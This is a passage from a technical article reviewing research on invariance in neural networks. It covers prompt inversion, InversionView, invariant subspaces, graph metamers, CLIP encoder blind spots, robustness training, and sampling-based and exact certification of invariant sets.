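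In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition, that the model must produce exactly the same continuation when it always chooses the most probable next token. They found 208 ten-token prompts, mostly gibberish, that made Pythia-6.9B reproduce its continuation of a natural text. They deleted the tokens that made no difference, then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens. For 76.4% of the remaining tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The median number of substitutes was 15, but the average was 303, because some tokens could be replaced with almost anything. When a token had few substitutes, they tended to be near-synonyms, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

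Text has the advantage of being made of discrete tokens. A computer can try thousands of substitutes for each token, whereas nobody can try every slightly different photograph, so the result doesn't depend on what a generator happens to produce. However, this search covers only prompts that differ by one token.

### Looking inside a model with InversionView

Comparing outputs can't show where in the model a piece of information was lost. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, examine one component of a transformer at a time, and accept every input whose activation there is close enough to the original's:

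{x : D(f(x), f(x_q)) ≤ ε}

Here x_q is the original input, f(x) is the component's activation, D is a distance and ε is the threshold. In most of their work, D is the ordinary distance divided by the size of the original activation.

Their generator, which they call the decoder, is another transformer that takes an activation and writes an input one token at a time. They train it on pairs of inputs and activations, which teaches it to recover the exact original. To get more varied samples, they make its token choices more random or add noise to the activation. They then run every sample through the subject model and measure its distance, so the analyst can see which samples are within the threshold.

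One case study uses a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, because v occurs eight times before the bar. It gets 99.5% of test examples right. Huang and colleagues followed an input whose query letter is g, which occurs three times.

They started at the g after the bar, just after the first layer had gathered information from the earlier letters. Every sample within the threshold had g after the bar, but some contained three g's and others four. One step later, only samples with three g's were still within the threshold, so that step had made the count more precise. In the second layer, the colon gathered information from the g. The samples within the threshold at the colon still had a count of three, but the letter after the bar could now be c, m or some other letter. The model had largely discarded the letter at the point where only the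 count mattered, which is a desirable invariance.

Huang and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing activations along the route with those from an input that differed in one letter. Replacing either of the two activations they had identified alone produced the full change in the answer. But when they used inputs that differed in more ways, including length, they found that the model also relies on clues from position, so the first explanation was correct but incomplete.

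### How the threshold affects the finding

Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 after looking at the samples, rather than deriving it. They chose a threshold that summarised the samples well and were prepared to adjust it if the resulting explanation of the model made no sense.

This choice matters a lot in another of their case studies, a transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. The table describes the samples they show for one component when the input is 550 + 737.

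| Threshold | What the samples within it have in common |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | The first number begins with 5 and the second with 7 |
| 0.05 | One number begins with 5 and the other with 7 |
| 0.1 | One number begins with 5 and the other with 6 or 7 |
| 0.2 | At least one number begins with 5 |

Huang and colleagues argue that changing the threshold makes the conclusions more or less detailed, not contradictory. This is fair as a description of what the component represents, but an analyst who asks whether the component ignores the order of the numbers would get "yes" at a threshold of 0.05 and "no" at 0.005.

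A very small threshold can also be misleading, because it can make information that the model does not use look important. At the plus sign in 982 + 347, the closest samples all began with 98, so the activations there contained information about those digits. But these activations never differed by more than 0.0184 between any two inputs, and replacing them with their average had almost no effect on the answers.

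The addition model is also a clear example of excessive invariance. The part that predicts the first digit of the answer doesn't reliably receive the carry from the ones column. In 362 + 439, for example, the ones add up to 11, the carry brings the tens to 10, and the answer is 801. A model that ignored the ones column would begin its answer with 7. The model was 98% accurate, and Huang and colleagues found that this fault accounted for all its mistakes.

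Because there are only 810,000 possible additions, they could also check whether the decoder was overlooking part of the set. For eight activations, they calculated the decoder's probability for every possible input, and no input close to the original had an unusually low probability. This check isn't possible for ordinary sentences, because there are too many to list. To apply InversionView to GPT-2 Small, they trained the decoder on sentences of a single type, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The results agreed with an earlier study for 23 of 26 components, but the samples could reveal only invariances that appear in sentences like these.

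### Invariant subspaces

Researchers can also study a language model's invariances without generating any text. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) built 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group has an anchor sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", 20 paraphrases ("Which language holds official status in France?") and 20 sentences with a different meaning ("What is the national currency of France?"). They used half of the paraphrases and half of the sentences with a different meaning to find the subspace, and the rest to test it.

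For each variant, they measure how far the last token's hidden state moves from the anchor's, and call this movement Δz. Averaging the products ΔzΔzᵀ gives one table for the ten paraphrases, S_sp, and another for the ten changes of meaning, S_sc. They then solve

S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v

where v is a direction in the space of hidden states and εI is a small correction that prevents division by zero. Leaving the correction aside, λ is the average squared movement along v when the meaning changes, divided by the average squared movement when only the wording changes.

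Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently. Paraphrasing typically moves the first by 4 and the second by 1, while changing the meaning moves the first by 5 and the second by 6. The first direction has λ = 5²/4² ≈ 1.6, and the second has λ = 6²/1² = 36. The invariant subspace consists of the directions with the largest λ, so it includes the second direction.

The invariant subspace can be confused with an invariant set. The subspace contains the information that stays stable when the wording changes, while an invariant set contains the differences a model ignores. In the original house model, the total number of bedrooms would be in the invariant subspace, and swapping bedrooms between floors would be a change within the invariant set.

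Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether nine open models use these subspaces. They replaced the part of a hidden state inside the subspace with the same part from another sentence, then measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the swap. The divergence was at most 0.052 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, between 0.337 and 0.427 when it was a sentence from the same group with a different meaning, and at least 0.974 when it came from another group.

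This is good evidence that the subspace contains information about meaning that affects the output, but weaker evidence that it separates meaning cleanly from wording. Replacing the rest of the hidden state instead also changed the predictions, by similar amounts for paraphrases and changes of meaning. Ten paraphrases can move a hidden state in at most ten independent directions out of thousands, so many directions may look stable only because there were too few paraphrases to test them. Testing on the other half of each group reduces this worry, but those sentences come from the same artificial dataset.

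Dasgupta and colleagues use the subspaces to identify an unknown model by comparing the relevant parts of its hidden states with those of known models and choosing the closest match. Across four model families, this method was right 95.5% of the time for the original models, 94.2% for fine-tuned versions and 92.3% for smaller models trained to imitate them. A standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation scored 86.1% on the original models. This could help someone trace a copied model if they can see its hidden states.

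None of this reconstructs an input. The researchers chose in advance to study paraphrasing, so the method has the same limitation as rotating test images. A decoder like InversionView's could reveal unexpected invariances by generating varied sentences that match the original only within the subspace. Huang and colleagues suggested applying their method to subspaces but had not yet done so.

Scale is another limitation. InversionView's largest subject model has 1.5 billion parameters, and Dasgupta and colleagues' largest has 16 billion. Nikolaou and colleagues went up to 70 billion, but only to look for collisions. All of these models have public weights, whereas outsiders can usually compare only the outputs of commercial systems. Melamed and colleagues gave several commercial models 100 garbled prompts found using the open model Vicuna. GPT-4 rated 62 of its own responses and 75 of Gemini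 Pro's as fully answering the original prompt. Recognisable fragments in the garbled prompts, such as "stars", may explain part of this.

### Metamers for graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, for example, each node is a research paper, an edge means that one paper cites another, and a node's features record which words the paper contains. A graph neural network (GNN) can sort the papers by subject. Each layer updates a node's representation by combining it with a weighted sum of its neighbours' representations. This sum loses information. With equal weights, neighbours with the values 1 and 3 contribute the same as two neighbours with the value 2.

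*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* adapts the metamer procedure from images and sound. The researchers keep the edges fixed, start with random features, and use gradient descent to match the activations of the first layer. Each feature is 1 if a paper contains a given word and 0 if it doesn't, but gradient descent needs to take small steps between those values. The researchers therefore give each word a score between 0 and 1, set the highest-scoring words to 1 and the rest to 0, and run the GNN on the result. They calculate the gradient as if the GNN had received the scores themselves. If three words have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and only one can be present, the GNN receives (1, 0, 0). Repeated small steps might raise the second score to 0.95, and the GNN would then receive (0, 1, 0).

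They tested six architectures on five datasets. Each cell below gives the cosine similarity between the new features and the originals, followed by the share of nodes whose predicted label stayed the same.

| Architecture | Cora | PubMed | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.4% / 96.4% | 22.2% / 99.9% | 5.0% / 84.3% |
| ChebNet | 14.8% / 96.0% | 24.3% / 99.9% | 5.0% / 86.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 12.6% / 95.9% | 21.2% / 99.9% | 5.8% / 89.4% |
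| GIN | 10.4% / 97.1% | 19.3% / 99.8% | 2.3% / 90.9% |
| GAT | 15.0% / 95.0% | 41.9% / 99.9% | 32.4% / 81.7% |
| Graphormer | 14.8% / 94.6% | 42.7% / 99.8% | 46.3% / 82.8% |

(Cora and PubMed are citation networks. Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages.)

If a paper and its metamer each contain 20 words, a similarity of 11.4% means they share only about two. GAT and Graphormer, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, usually kept more of the original features.

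The researchers combine the two percentages into a consistency score:

S_feat × S_match + (1 − S_feat) × (1 − S_match)

The score is high when similar features get the same labels or different features get different labels. But because the edges haven't changed, a metamer with exactly the same first-layer activations as the original would have to get all the same labels. A lower label match therefore partly reflects a failed search, which raises the score. GCN scores higher on Squirrel (19.2%) than on Cora (14.1%), even though its Squirrel metamers have less in common with the originals.

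It is also doubtful that all of this invariance is excessive. Nobody judged which subject a metamer's features suggest, and the search has no prior to keep word combinations realistic. In another experiment, the researchers retrained each GNN on metamers from PubMed and tested it on the original data. They describe some of the accuracy losses as dramatic, but the largest they report is 4.6 percentage points. The metamers and the unchanged edges evidently still contained most of what the networks needed to learn the task.

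*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) provides stronger evidence of excessive invariance because it uses artificial graphs whose correct labels are known. Every GNN tested kept its prediction for some graphs after an alteration had changed the correct label. The paper calls this over-robustness and finds that it accounts for a considerable part of what standard tests count as robustness to attack.

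The metamer researchers also tried to change the edges while keeping the features fixed, using the same combination of scores and yes-or-no choices, but only on GCN and ChebNet. The structural similarity to the original graph stayed close to 100%, but only about 80% of the labels matched. They concluded that these models appear to have no structural metamers, although their abstract describes metamers that differ significantly in both structure and features.

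A failed search can't rule out structural metamers, and some exist in simple cases. If six nodes all have the same features, a standard GNN cannot distinguish a ring of six from two separate triangles, because every node has two identical neighbours in both. The study's similarity measure, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, compares graphs in much the same way and would also treat these two as identical.

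Four changes to the networks raised the consistency score for features: replacing ReLU with ELU, which does not turn all negative numbers into zero; adding connections that let signals skip a layer; using adversarial training; and increasing the number of values computed for each node from 16 to 32 or 64. Adversarial training gave the steadiest improvement.

They explain these results with the rank formula from the house model, which may also explain why widening a layer has a limited effect. With 1,000 features per node, a layer that computes 16 numbers is unaffected by changes in at least 984 directions, and one that computes 64 is unaffected by changes in at least 936.

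## Has invariance analysis helped anyone build a better model?

The graph researchers judged their four design changes by the same metamer score that had revealed the problem. A higher score shows that the metamers changed, but it doesn't show that the networks got better at sorting papers by subject. A study would provide stronger evidence if researchers found an unwanted invariance by reconstruction, changed the model to remove it, and measured an improvement on data they hadn't used to find the fault.

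Developers could make such a change in the training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, or in the choice of components. They could also repeat the analysis on each new version of a model to catch faults as they appear.

### A classifier that keeps what it ignores

Jacobsen and colleagues tried changing the training objective. They first built a network that makes the ignored information easy to inspect. Their fully invertible RevNet, F, can run backwards, so it loses nothing. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers with two parts:

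F(x) = (z_s, z_n)

The first part, z_s, contains one logit for each class, and only these logits determine the classification. The second part, z_n, contains everything the classifier ignores.

An invertible version of the house model could output (x1 + x2, x3) as z_s and x1 − x2 as z_n. The house (1, 2, 5) gives (3, 5) and −1, while (3, 0, 8) gives (3, 8) and 3. Combining the first house's z_s with the second's z_n and running the model backwards produces (3, 0, 5), which is in the first house's invariant set.

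Jacobsen and colleagues did the same with images. They combined z_s from one image with z_n from another, and a single backward pass, with no search and no fiber loss, produced an image with exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, the new image looked like the one that supplied z_n, but the network gave it the same 1,000 class probabilities as the one that supplied z_s. The network's error rate was 29.5%, between those of ResNet-18 (30.4%) and ResNet-50 (24.7%), so an unusually poor classifier does not explain the result. Gradient descent produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

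These images show that the invariant sets contain members of the wrong class, but not how common such members are. Mixing two images gives samples from the real distribution only if z_s and z_n are independent, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

### Why the usual objective allows this

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct class. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, so a network that already predicts the label reliably from one feature can barely reduce its loss by learning a second.

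Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reveals about b. For an image x with the label y,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is what z_n adds once z_s is known. It can be zero even if z_n alone would identify the label perfectly, and the experimental results were close to this. A second classifier, trained only on the z_n that the original classifier ignored, misread 0.34% of MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original.

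Their alternative, the independence cross-entropy loss, uses this second classifier, D, during training:

min_F max_D [−log p_F(y | z_s) + log p_D(y | z_n)]

D learns to predict the label from z_n, while F learns to make D fail without losing its own accuracy. F can succeed only by moving the evidence about the label out of z_n. A further term stabilises training and encourages the two parts to be independent.

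They prove that the logits will then keep all the available information about the label even if the data change. The proof assumes that z_n contains no information about the label before or after the change, and that the logits and z_n are no more informative together than separately. In practice, D's error rate when predicting the label from z_n rose from 0.34% to 27.7%. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time, so z_n still contained a good deal of information about the label, and the first assumption did not hold.

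The new loss still helped. Test error on ordinary digits stayed at about 0.4%, and swapping z_n between images now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. Jacobsen and colleagues then added a clue to the training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit, and in another, each digit had its own kind of background texture. The test images lacked the pixel in the first version and had textures assigned at random in the second. The table shows the error rates on these test images.

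| Planted clue | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to almost 38 points for the pixel and about 28 for the texture, but these figures compare a different network trained with the new loss to the ResNet. With the network held constant, the improvements are 22 and 14 points, which is still a large effect for a change of loss.

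This work comes close to showing that invariance analysis can help build a better model, but only on a toy problem. Jacobsen and colleagues designed both the loss and the test. They had found the fault on ImageNet too, but they tried the loss only on variants of MNIST. Even the improved network misclassified more than a third of the digits once the pixel was removed. The loss also requires an invertible network, because an ordinary one has no z_n to train on.

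### Robustness training can add an unwanted invariance

A new training objective can also make excessive invariance worse. Many defences against adversarial examples train a classifier to give the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a training example. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no value of ε is right, because the distance between two inputs does not reliably indicate whether they have the same meaning.

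Suppose a buyer cares only whether a house has a bedroom on the ground floor. The house (2, 1, 5) is suitable. Removing its downstairs bedroom gives (2, 0, 5), which is 1 away but unsuitable. Moving the original house four kilometres further from the station gives (2, 1, 9), which is 4 away but still suitable. Training with an ε of 0.9 does nothing to prevent a mistake on (2, 1, 9), while training with an ε of 4 rewards the model for classifying (2, 0, 5) as suitable.

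A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had it could classify every input by looking up its nearest labelled example.

They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their software tried small shifts and rotations to find a similar training image of a different digit, then altered the test digit to resemble it. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, while the other could change every pixel by up to ε on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

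Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Attacks that changed a few pixels (about 26 on average) succeeded on 55% of the images. The software's attacks succeeded on 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, and attacks made by hand at ε = 0.4 succeeded on 88%.

The next table shows how often three classifiers agreed with people about images whose label had changed.

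| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training (ε = 0.3) | Binary-ABS defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56%* | 47% |
| All pixels, ε = 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| All pixels, ε = 0.4 | 51% | 16%* | 8% |

(An asterisk marks changes outside the limits that the defence was designed for.)

The middle row probably covers only 21 images, and even the undefended classifier did badly on them. But the defended classifiers did worse in every row, as did the three other defences in the study. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of classifiers with different values of ε, and those trained with higher values agreed with people less. A classifier trained with ε = 0.2 already did worse than an undefended one on the larger changes.

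Their most striking case is a classifier whose developers had proved that it would be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the software had altered within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it rests on the assumption that the right label never changes within the limit.

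Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the fault because the digits in MNIST are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, and small changes to an image hardly affect that number, but it is of little use for identifying handwritten digits in general. Adding shifted and rotated images to the training data made the robust classifiers agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended classifier.

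This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier for people to recognise, because a metamer matches a whole layer, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final label. They cite earlier work in which robust networks rarely gave nearly the same logits to images of different classes. A network's layers can therefore become more humanlike while its labels become too insensitive to small but meaningful changes, so a developer has to test for both.

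It is less certain how far the result extends beyond MNIST, which the researchers chose because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. But they show that changes of the same size to an ImageNet photograph can either add faint noise or replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, so the same conflict should arise on ImageNet once networks become robust enough.

### Photographs that CLIP confuses

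The most influential practical attempt to build a better model using invariance analysis concerns CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. Many systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that some of these systems' mistakes come from this encoder.

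They searched two large collections for pairs of photographs that CLIP represents almost identically but DINOv2 does not. The cosine similarity had to be above 0.95 for CLIP (an angle of less than about 18 degrees) and below 0.6 for DINOv2 (more than about 53 degrees). This kind of search finds only differences that occur in the collections, but because the photographs are real, the differences can't be artifacts of an image generator.

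The researchers looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as which way a dog is facing. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A system gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, the best system tested in late 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and the open systems did worse than guessing.

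Larger versions of CLIP did not solve the problem. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation and counting, and made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP models without a language model. The original CLIP scored 19.3%, and a version with nearly twelve times as many parameters scored 33.3%. More parameters and training data clearly helped with only two of the nine kinds.

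### Adding a second encoder

Tong and colleagues then changed the vision encoder of LLaVA, an open system that connects CLIP to a language model. When they replaced three-quarters of the CLIP signal with DINOv2's, the MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but the instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the scores were 13.4% and 68.5.

Their better solution alternated the two signals, so that the language model received CLIP's description of each part of the image followed by DINOv2's. They also tried this on a newer version, LLaVA-1.5.

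| Test | CLIP only | CLIP and DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| POPE (reporting objects that aren't there) | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA benchmark | 84.7 | 81.8 |
| MMBench | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| VQAv2 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| MM-Vet | 35.4 | 34.6 |

On the other seven benchmarks, five scores fell, two of them by less than a point, though Tong and colleagues call the results comparable. The gain on MMVP is ten more pairs out of 150, and the language model has to process twice as much visual input to get it.

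MMVP is also not independent of the change, because its pairs were chosen partly because DINOv2 can tell them apart. This should favour a system that contains DINOv2. The advantage may be small, because in a lower-resolution experiment DINOv2 scored 28.0% and MAE, an encoder that had no role in choosing the pairs, scored 27.3%, a difference of one pair. But the pairs were also chosen because they confuse CLIP, so almost any second encoder should help with them. The tests unrelated to how the pairs were chosen do not show a better system overall.

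### Was the information really missing?

Li, Koh and Du (2024) dispute the diagnosis in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. CLIP's encoder produces one summary representation of the whole image and, in the version they studied, 576 representations of small patches. Tong and colleagues compared the summaries, but LLaVA receives the patch representations. Two photographs can have almost the same summary but quite different patch representations, so the representations LLaVA uses need not share the summary's invariances.

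Their main test uses pairs of photographs that differ in where an object is, such as to the left or right of another. A model has to match both photographs with the right captions. On one set of left–right pairs, CLIP got 1.9% right, while LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% using the same unchanged encoder, so the patches must contain the positions. When the researchers trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary, it scored 8.7%, while their own retrained version with patches scored 68.9%.

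They also changed how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words, giving more weight to the image, without changing the encoder. This raised its score by about six points, about as much as adding DINOv2 did. So the CLIP pairs did expose a real weakness in these systems, but a developer who concluded that the encoder had to be replaced would have missed a simpler remedy. For the same reason, the example of the Qwen encoder and the patient whose heart is on the right may not show that the encoder needs replacing.

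Other systems that use the same CLIP encoder have since done better. In tests by Li, Koh and Du, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% of the MMVP pairs right, and LLaMA-3-V, which has a newer language model, got 50.0%. They scored the answers differently, so these figures are not comparable with the 24.7% above. Newer commercial systems still make visual mistakes on a separate benchmark, *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026). Across its three groups of tasks, GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. We can't tell from those scores whether either system still confuses the kinds of pairs that Tong and colleagues found.

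### Training an encoder to keep more detail

Another way to address CLIP's blind spots is to retrain its encoder using a generator. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from unCLIP, a diffusion model like that of Bordes and colleagues but conditioned on CLIP's representations. It then reverses the training by keeping the generator fixed and adjusting the encoder.

Their aim is to maximise the information that the representation E(x) contains about the image:

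I(x; E(x)) = H(x) − H(x | E(x))

H(x) is the uncertainty about an image before anyone sees its representation, and H(x | E(x)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The encoder can't affect the first term, so it has to reduce the second. In practice, training adjusts the encoder to reduce the generator G's error in predicting the noise ε in a noisy photograph x_t:

‖ε − ε_G(x_t, t, E(x))‖²

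In the house model, a generator that receives only the total number of bedrooms cannot determine which floor each one is on. Its errors would be smaller if the encoder also passed on how many are upstairs.

Keeping the generator fixed discourages the encoder from drifting so far that it no longer matches CLIP's text encoder, because the generator works only with representations like those it was trained on. An earlier method, DIVA, from *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better* (2024), put a trainable layer between the encoder and a text-to-image generator. Li, Zhao and colleagues object that this layer can learn some of what the encoder should learn.

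The researchers report that their method improves on the original CLIP and on DIVA at MMVP-VLM, at labelling the regions of an image, and at answering questions as part of a larger system. Retraining took 15 to 32 hours on eight processors. Of all these projects, this one comes closest to using invariance analysis to build a better model. Reconstructions showed that CLIP was losing detail, so the researchers changed the encoder and measured improvements on tests that other people had designed.

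The objective rewards the encoder for keeping as much detail as possible, whatever anyone saw in the reconstructions, and nobody judges which invariances were unwanted. If the generator draws front doors, an encoder of houses would learn to record their colour as well as the ground-floor bedroom. Some of that extra detail may be what a classifier should ignore.

There is some evidence, although it is disputed, that training CLIP's encoder to capture more detail this way makes it worse at classifying images, the task CLIP is best known for. GenHancer, a similar method, trains its own generators for the purpose. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) notes that when Li, Zhao and colleagues tested GenHancer's released model, it classified only 40.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but that GenHancer's own paper contradicts this result. The original CLIP gets 75.5% in the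 figures from Tong and colleagues. Two later papers, *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) and *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026), add further terms to this kind of training to try to make the representation more balanced.

MMVP-VLM is also a weak test of these methods. It has only 135 pairs, 15 of each kind, so one pair moves the score for its kind by 6.67 points. Tong and colleagues also built it from pairs that confuse the original CLIP, so a retrained encoder could do better simply by differing from the original. Retraining the same encoder on the same photographs without the generator would show how much of the gain comes from reconstruction.

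### Checking each version during development

Rousselot and colleagues propose a more modest use, which is to draw a few guided samples from every new version of a model, but they have not tried it. Their experiments compare finished models, not successive versions of one model, and they did not retrain any model after finding a fault. Both Rombach and colleagues and Bordes and colleagues sampled from networks at successive stages of training and saw large changes, but neither group used these results to change the training.

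A small number of samples would also limit what a team could learn. If a fault appears in 10% of samples on average, 20 independent samples have an 88% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 18%. Comparing versions is even harder. Suppose the fault appears in 6 of 20 samples from the old version and 3 of 20 from the new one. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much almost half the time. The team would also have to recompute its baselines for every version, because the fiber loss has no natural scale.

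It would make more sense to use sampling to find a possible fault and then write a fixed test for it, as Tong and colleagues did with their pairs. If samples from an X-ray classifier suggest that it ignores a faint line at the edge of the lung, the team could collect real X-rays with and without the line and run every later version on them. To find out whether fixing the fault improves the model, the team could retrain the classifier to respond to the line and compare it with a copy given the same amount of extra training without that aim, testing both on X-rays set aside from another hospital.

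## Can invariance analysis give a guarantee?

A retrained X-ray classifier may do better on another hospital's images but still ignore the faint line in images nobody tested. A hospital might therefore want a guarantee that such cases are absent or very rare.

Sampling can prove that a fault exists. One pair of X-rays that a classifier scores alike but radiologists diagnose differently is enough, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning both images. Proving that no fault exists is much harder, because the analyst sees only a few members of the invariant set.

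### What a clean set of samples proves

Suppose an analyst draws n independent samples and an expert finds no harmful difference in any of them. If harmful differences occur at a rate p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 samples is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An analyst who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With n samples, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so getting it below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples. At 1.8 minutes per image, guidance would need 9 hours for 300 samples and more than 37 days for 30,000, and the expert would have to look at every image.

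The bound assumes that the samples are independent and belong to the invariant set. If they are so alike that they amount to only 40 independent samples, as in the earlier heat-flow problem, the upper bound rises to about 7%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the distribution that the generator samples. If the generator was trained only on bungalows, the analyst would conclude that at most 1% of houses with the representation (3, 5) are unsuitable for the wheelchair user, even though the share in the estate agent's full files is 60%.

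Even with a perfect generator, testing can miss rare but serious faults. If a classifier fails for every patient with a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, a test on 300 samples from the general population will miss the fault 97% of the time.

### Calculating the set for a small network

For a very small network, an analyst can calculate the invariant set instead of sampling from it. Take a single ReLU unit with two inputs:

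y = max(0, x1 − x2)

The inputs with x1 − x2 = 2, such as (3, 1) and (10, 8), form a line, and all of them give the output 2. The inputs where x1 is at most x2, such as (1, 1) and (0, 50), fill half of the plane, and all of them give the output 0. Far more changes to the input therefore leave the output the same when the unit is off (zero output) than when it is on.

*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) extends this to a layer of many units. Each unit that is on contributes an equation, and each unit that is off contributes an inequality. The invariant set contains the inputs that satisfy all of them. It can be a single point, a bounded shape with flat sides, or an unbounded region.

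A second unit, max(0, x1 + x2 − 4), shows the difference. If both units output 2, the equations x1 − x2 = 2 and x1 + x2 = 6 leave only the point (4, 2). If the second unit outputs 0 instead, x1 + x2 can be anything up to 4, so the set is a half-line that starts at (3, 1) and passes through (2, 0) and (1, −1). If a third unit, max(0, −x1), also outputs 0, x1 cannot be negative, and the set is only the segment from (3, 1) to (0, −2).

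In general, the set is bounded if every direction that leaves the active outputs unchanged eventually switches on a unit that was off. A computer can check this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

Behrmann and colleagues applied the rule to a network for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each. The network's first layer had 3,500 units. They took the set to be a single point when a digit activated at least 784 of these units. Between 723 and 784 active units, some sets were bounded and others were not. The bounded sets allowed only changes too small to see, so only the unbounded sets could reveal a serious invariance.

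They found such an invariance in a smaller network with 100 units in its first layer. They chose test digits that switched on very few of these units, then used linear programming to search all the images with exactly the same first-layer outputs for the one that best matched a target digit of another class. A 3 shared its outputs with images that resemble a 6 and a 4, so no later layer could tell them apart. Linear programming finds the true optimum, so the analyst also knows that no image in the set matches the target digit better by the same measure, which a sampler cannot establish.

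Several layers are much harder to handle than one. Each pattern of on and off units has its own equations and inequalities, and a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

### Certifying that a network ignores nothing

In *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023) avoid listing all these patterns by choosing an input and calculating two distances around it. Within distance r, no two inputs have the same output. Within distance R, no other input has the same output as the chosen one. For the function |x| and the input 3, r is 3, because a wider interval would include numbers on both sides of zero. R is 6, because −3, which is 6 away, has the same output as 3.

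To test whether a region B is small enough, they solve

maximise ‖x − y‖ subject to f(x) = f(y), with x and y in B

If the maximum is zero, the network f is invertible throughout the region. Otherwise, the solver returns two different inputs that f maps to the same output. This maximization is a mixed-integer program, meaning that some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, each of those unknowns is 0 if a particular ReLU is off and 1 if it is on. The solver can rule out large groups of on/off patterns at once, and the researchers repeat the test on regions of different sizes to find r.

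The networks are tiny. One has a single input, two hidden layers of 10 units and a single output. Another has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs, and it predicts the next state of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining oscillation. This network should be invertible because different states of the real system never turn into the same state. Cui and colleagues certified that it is invertible for inputs up to 3.08 from zero in each coordinate, slightly beyond the training data, which went up to 3.

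They also compared this network with nine copies from which they had removed 40% to 60% of the weights. For two networks f₁ and f₂, they solve

maximise ‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖ subject to f₁(x) = f₁(y)

If the maximum is zero, f₂ is invariant to every change that f₁ is invariant to. This is an exact version of the cross-check that Rousselot and colleagues ran on two X-ray classifiers, where the sampler could have missed a disagreement. The original network passed against all nine copies up to 3.08. In the other direction, the limit ranged from 2.65 to 4.55, depending on the copy.

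This kind of certificate does not suit a photo classifier, which has far fewer outputs than inputs and should ignore some differences between photos. r would be zero around a typical photograph. Cui and colleagues leave networks with different numbers of inputs and outputs to future work. The number of inputs in a photo is also a problem, because their method's running time increased more with the number of inputs than with the number of hidden units.

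### Bounding the set from outside or inside

A classifier's users need to know that it ignores nothing important. Preimage bounding comes closer to showing this. The analyst specifies a range of outputs, such as all scores that rank "healthy" first, and software calculates a region that provably contains either every input that produces those outputs or only such inputs.

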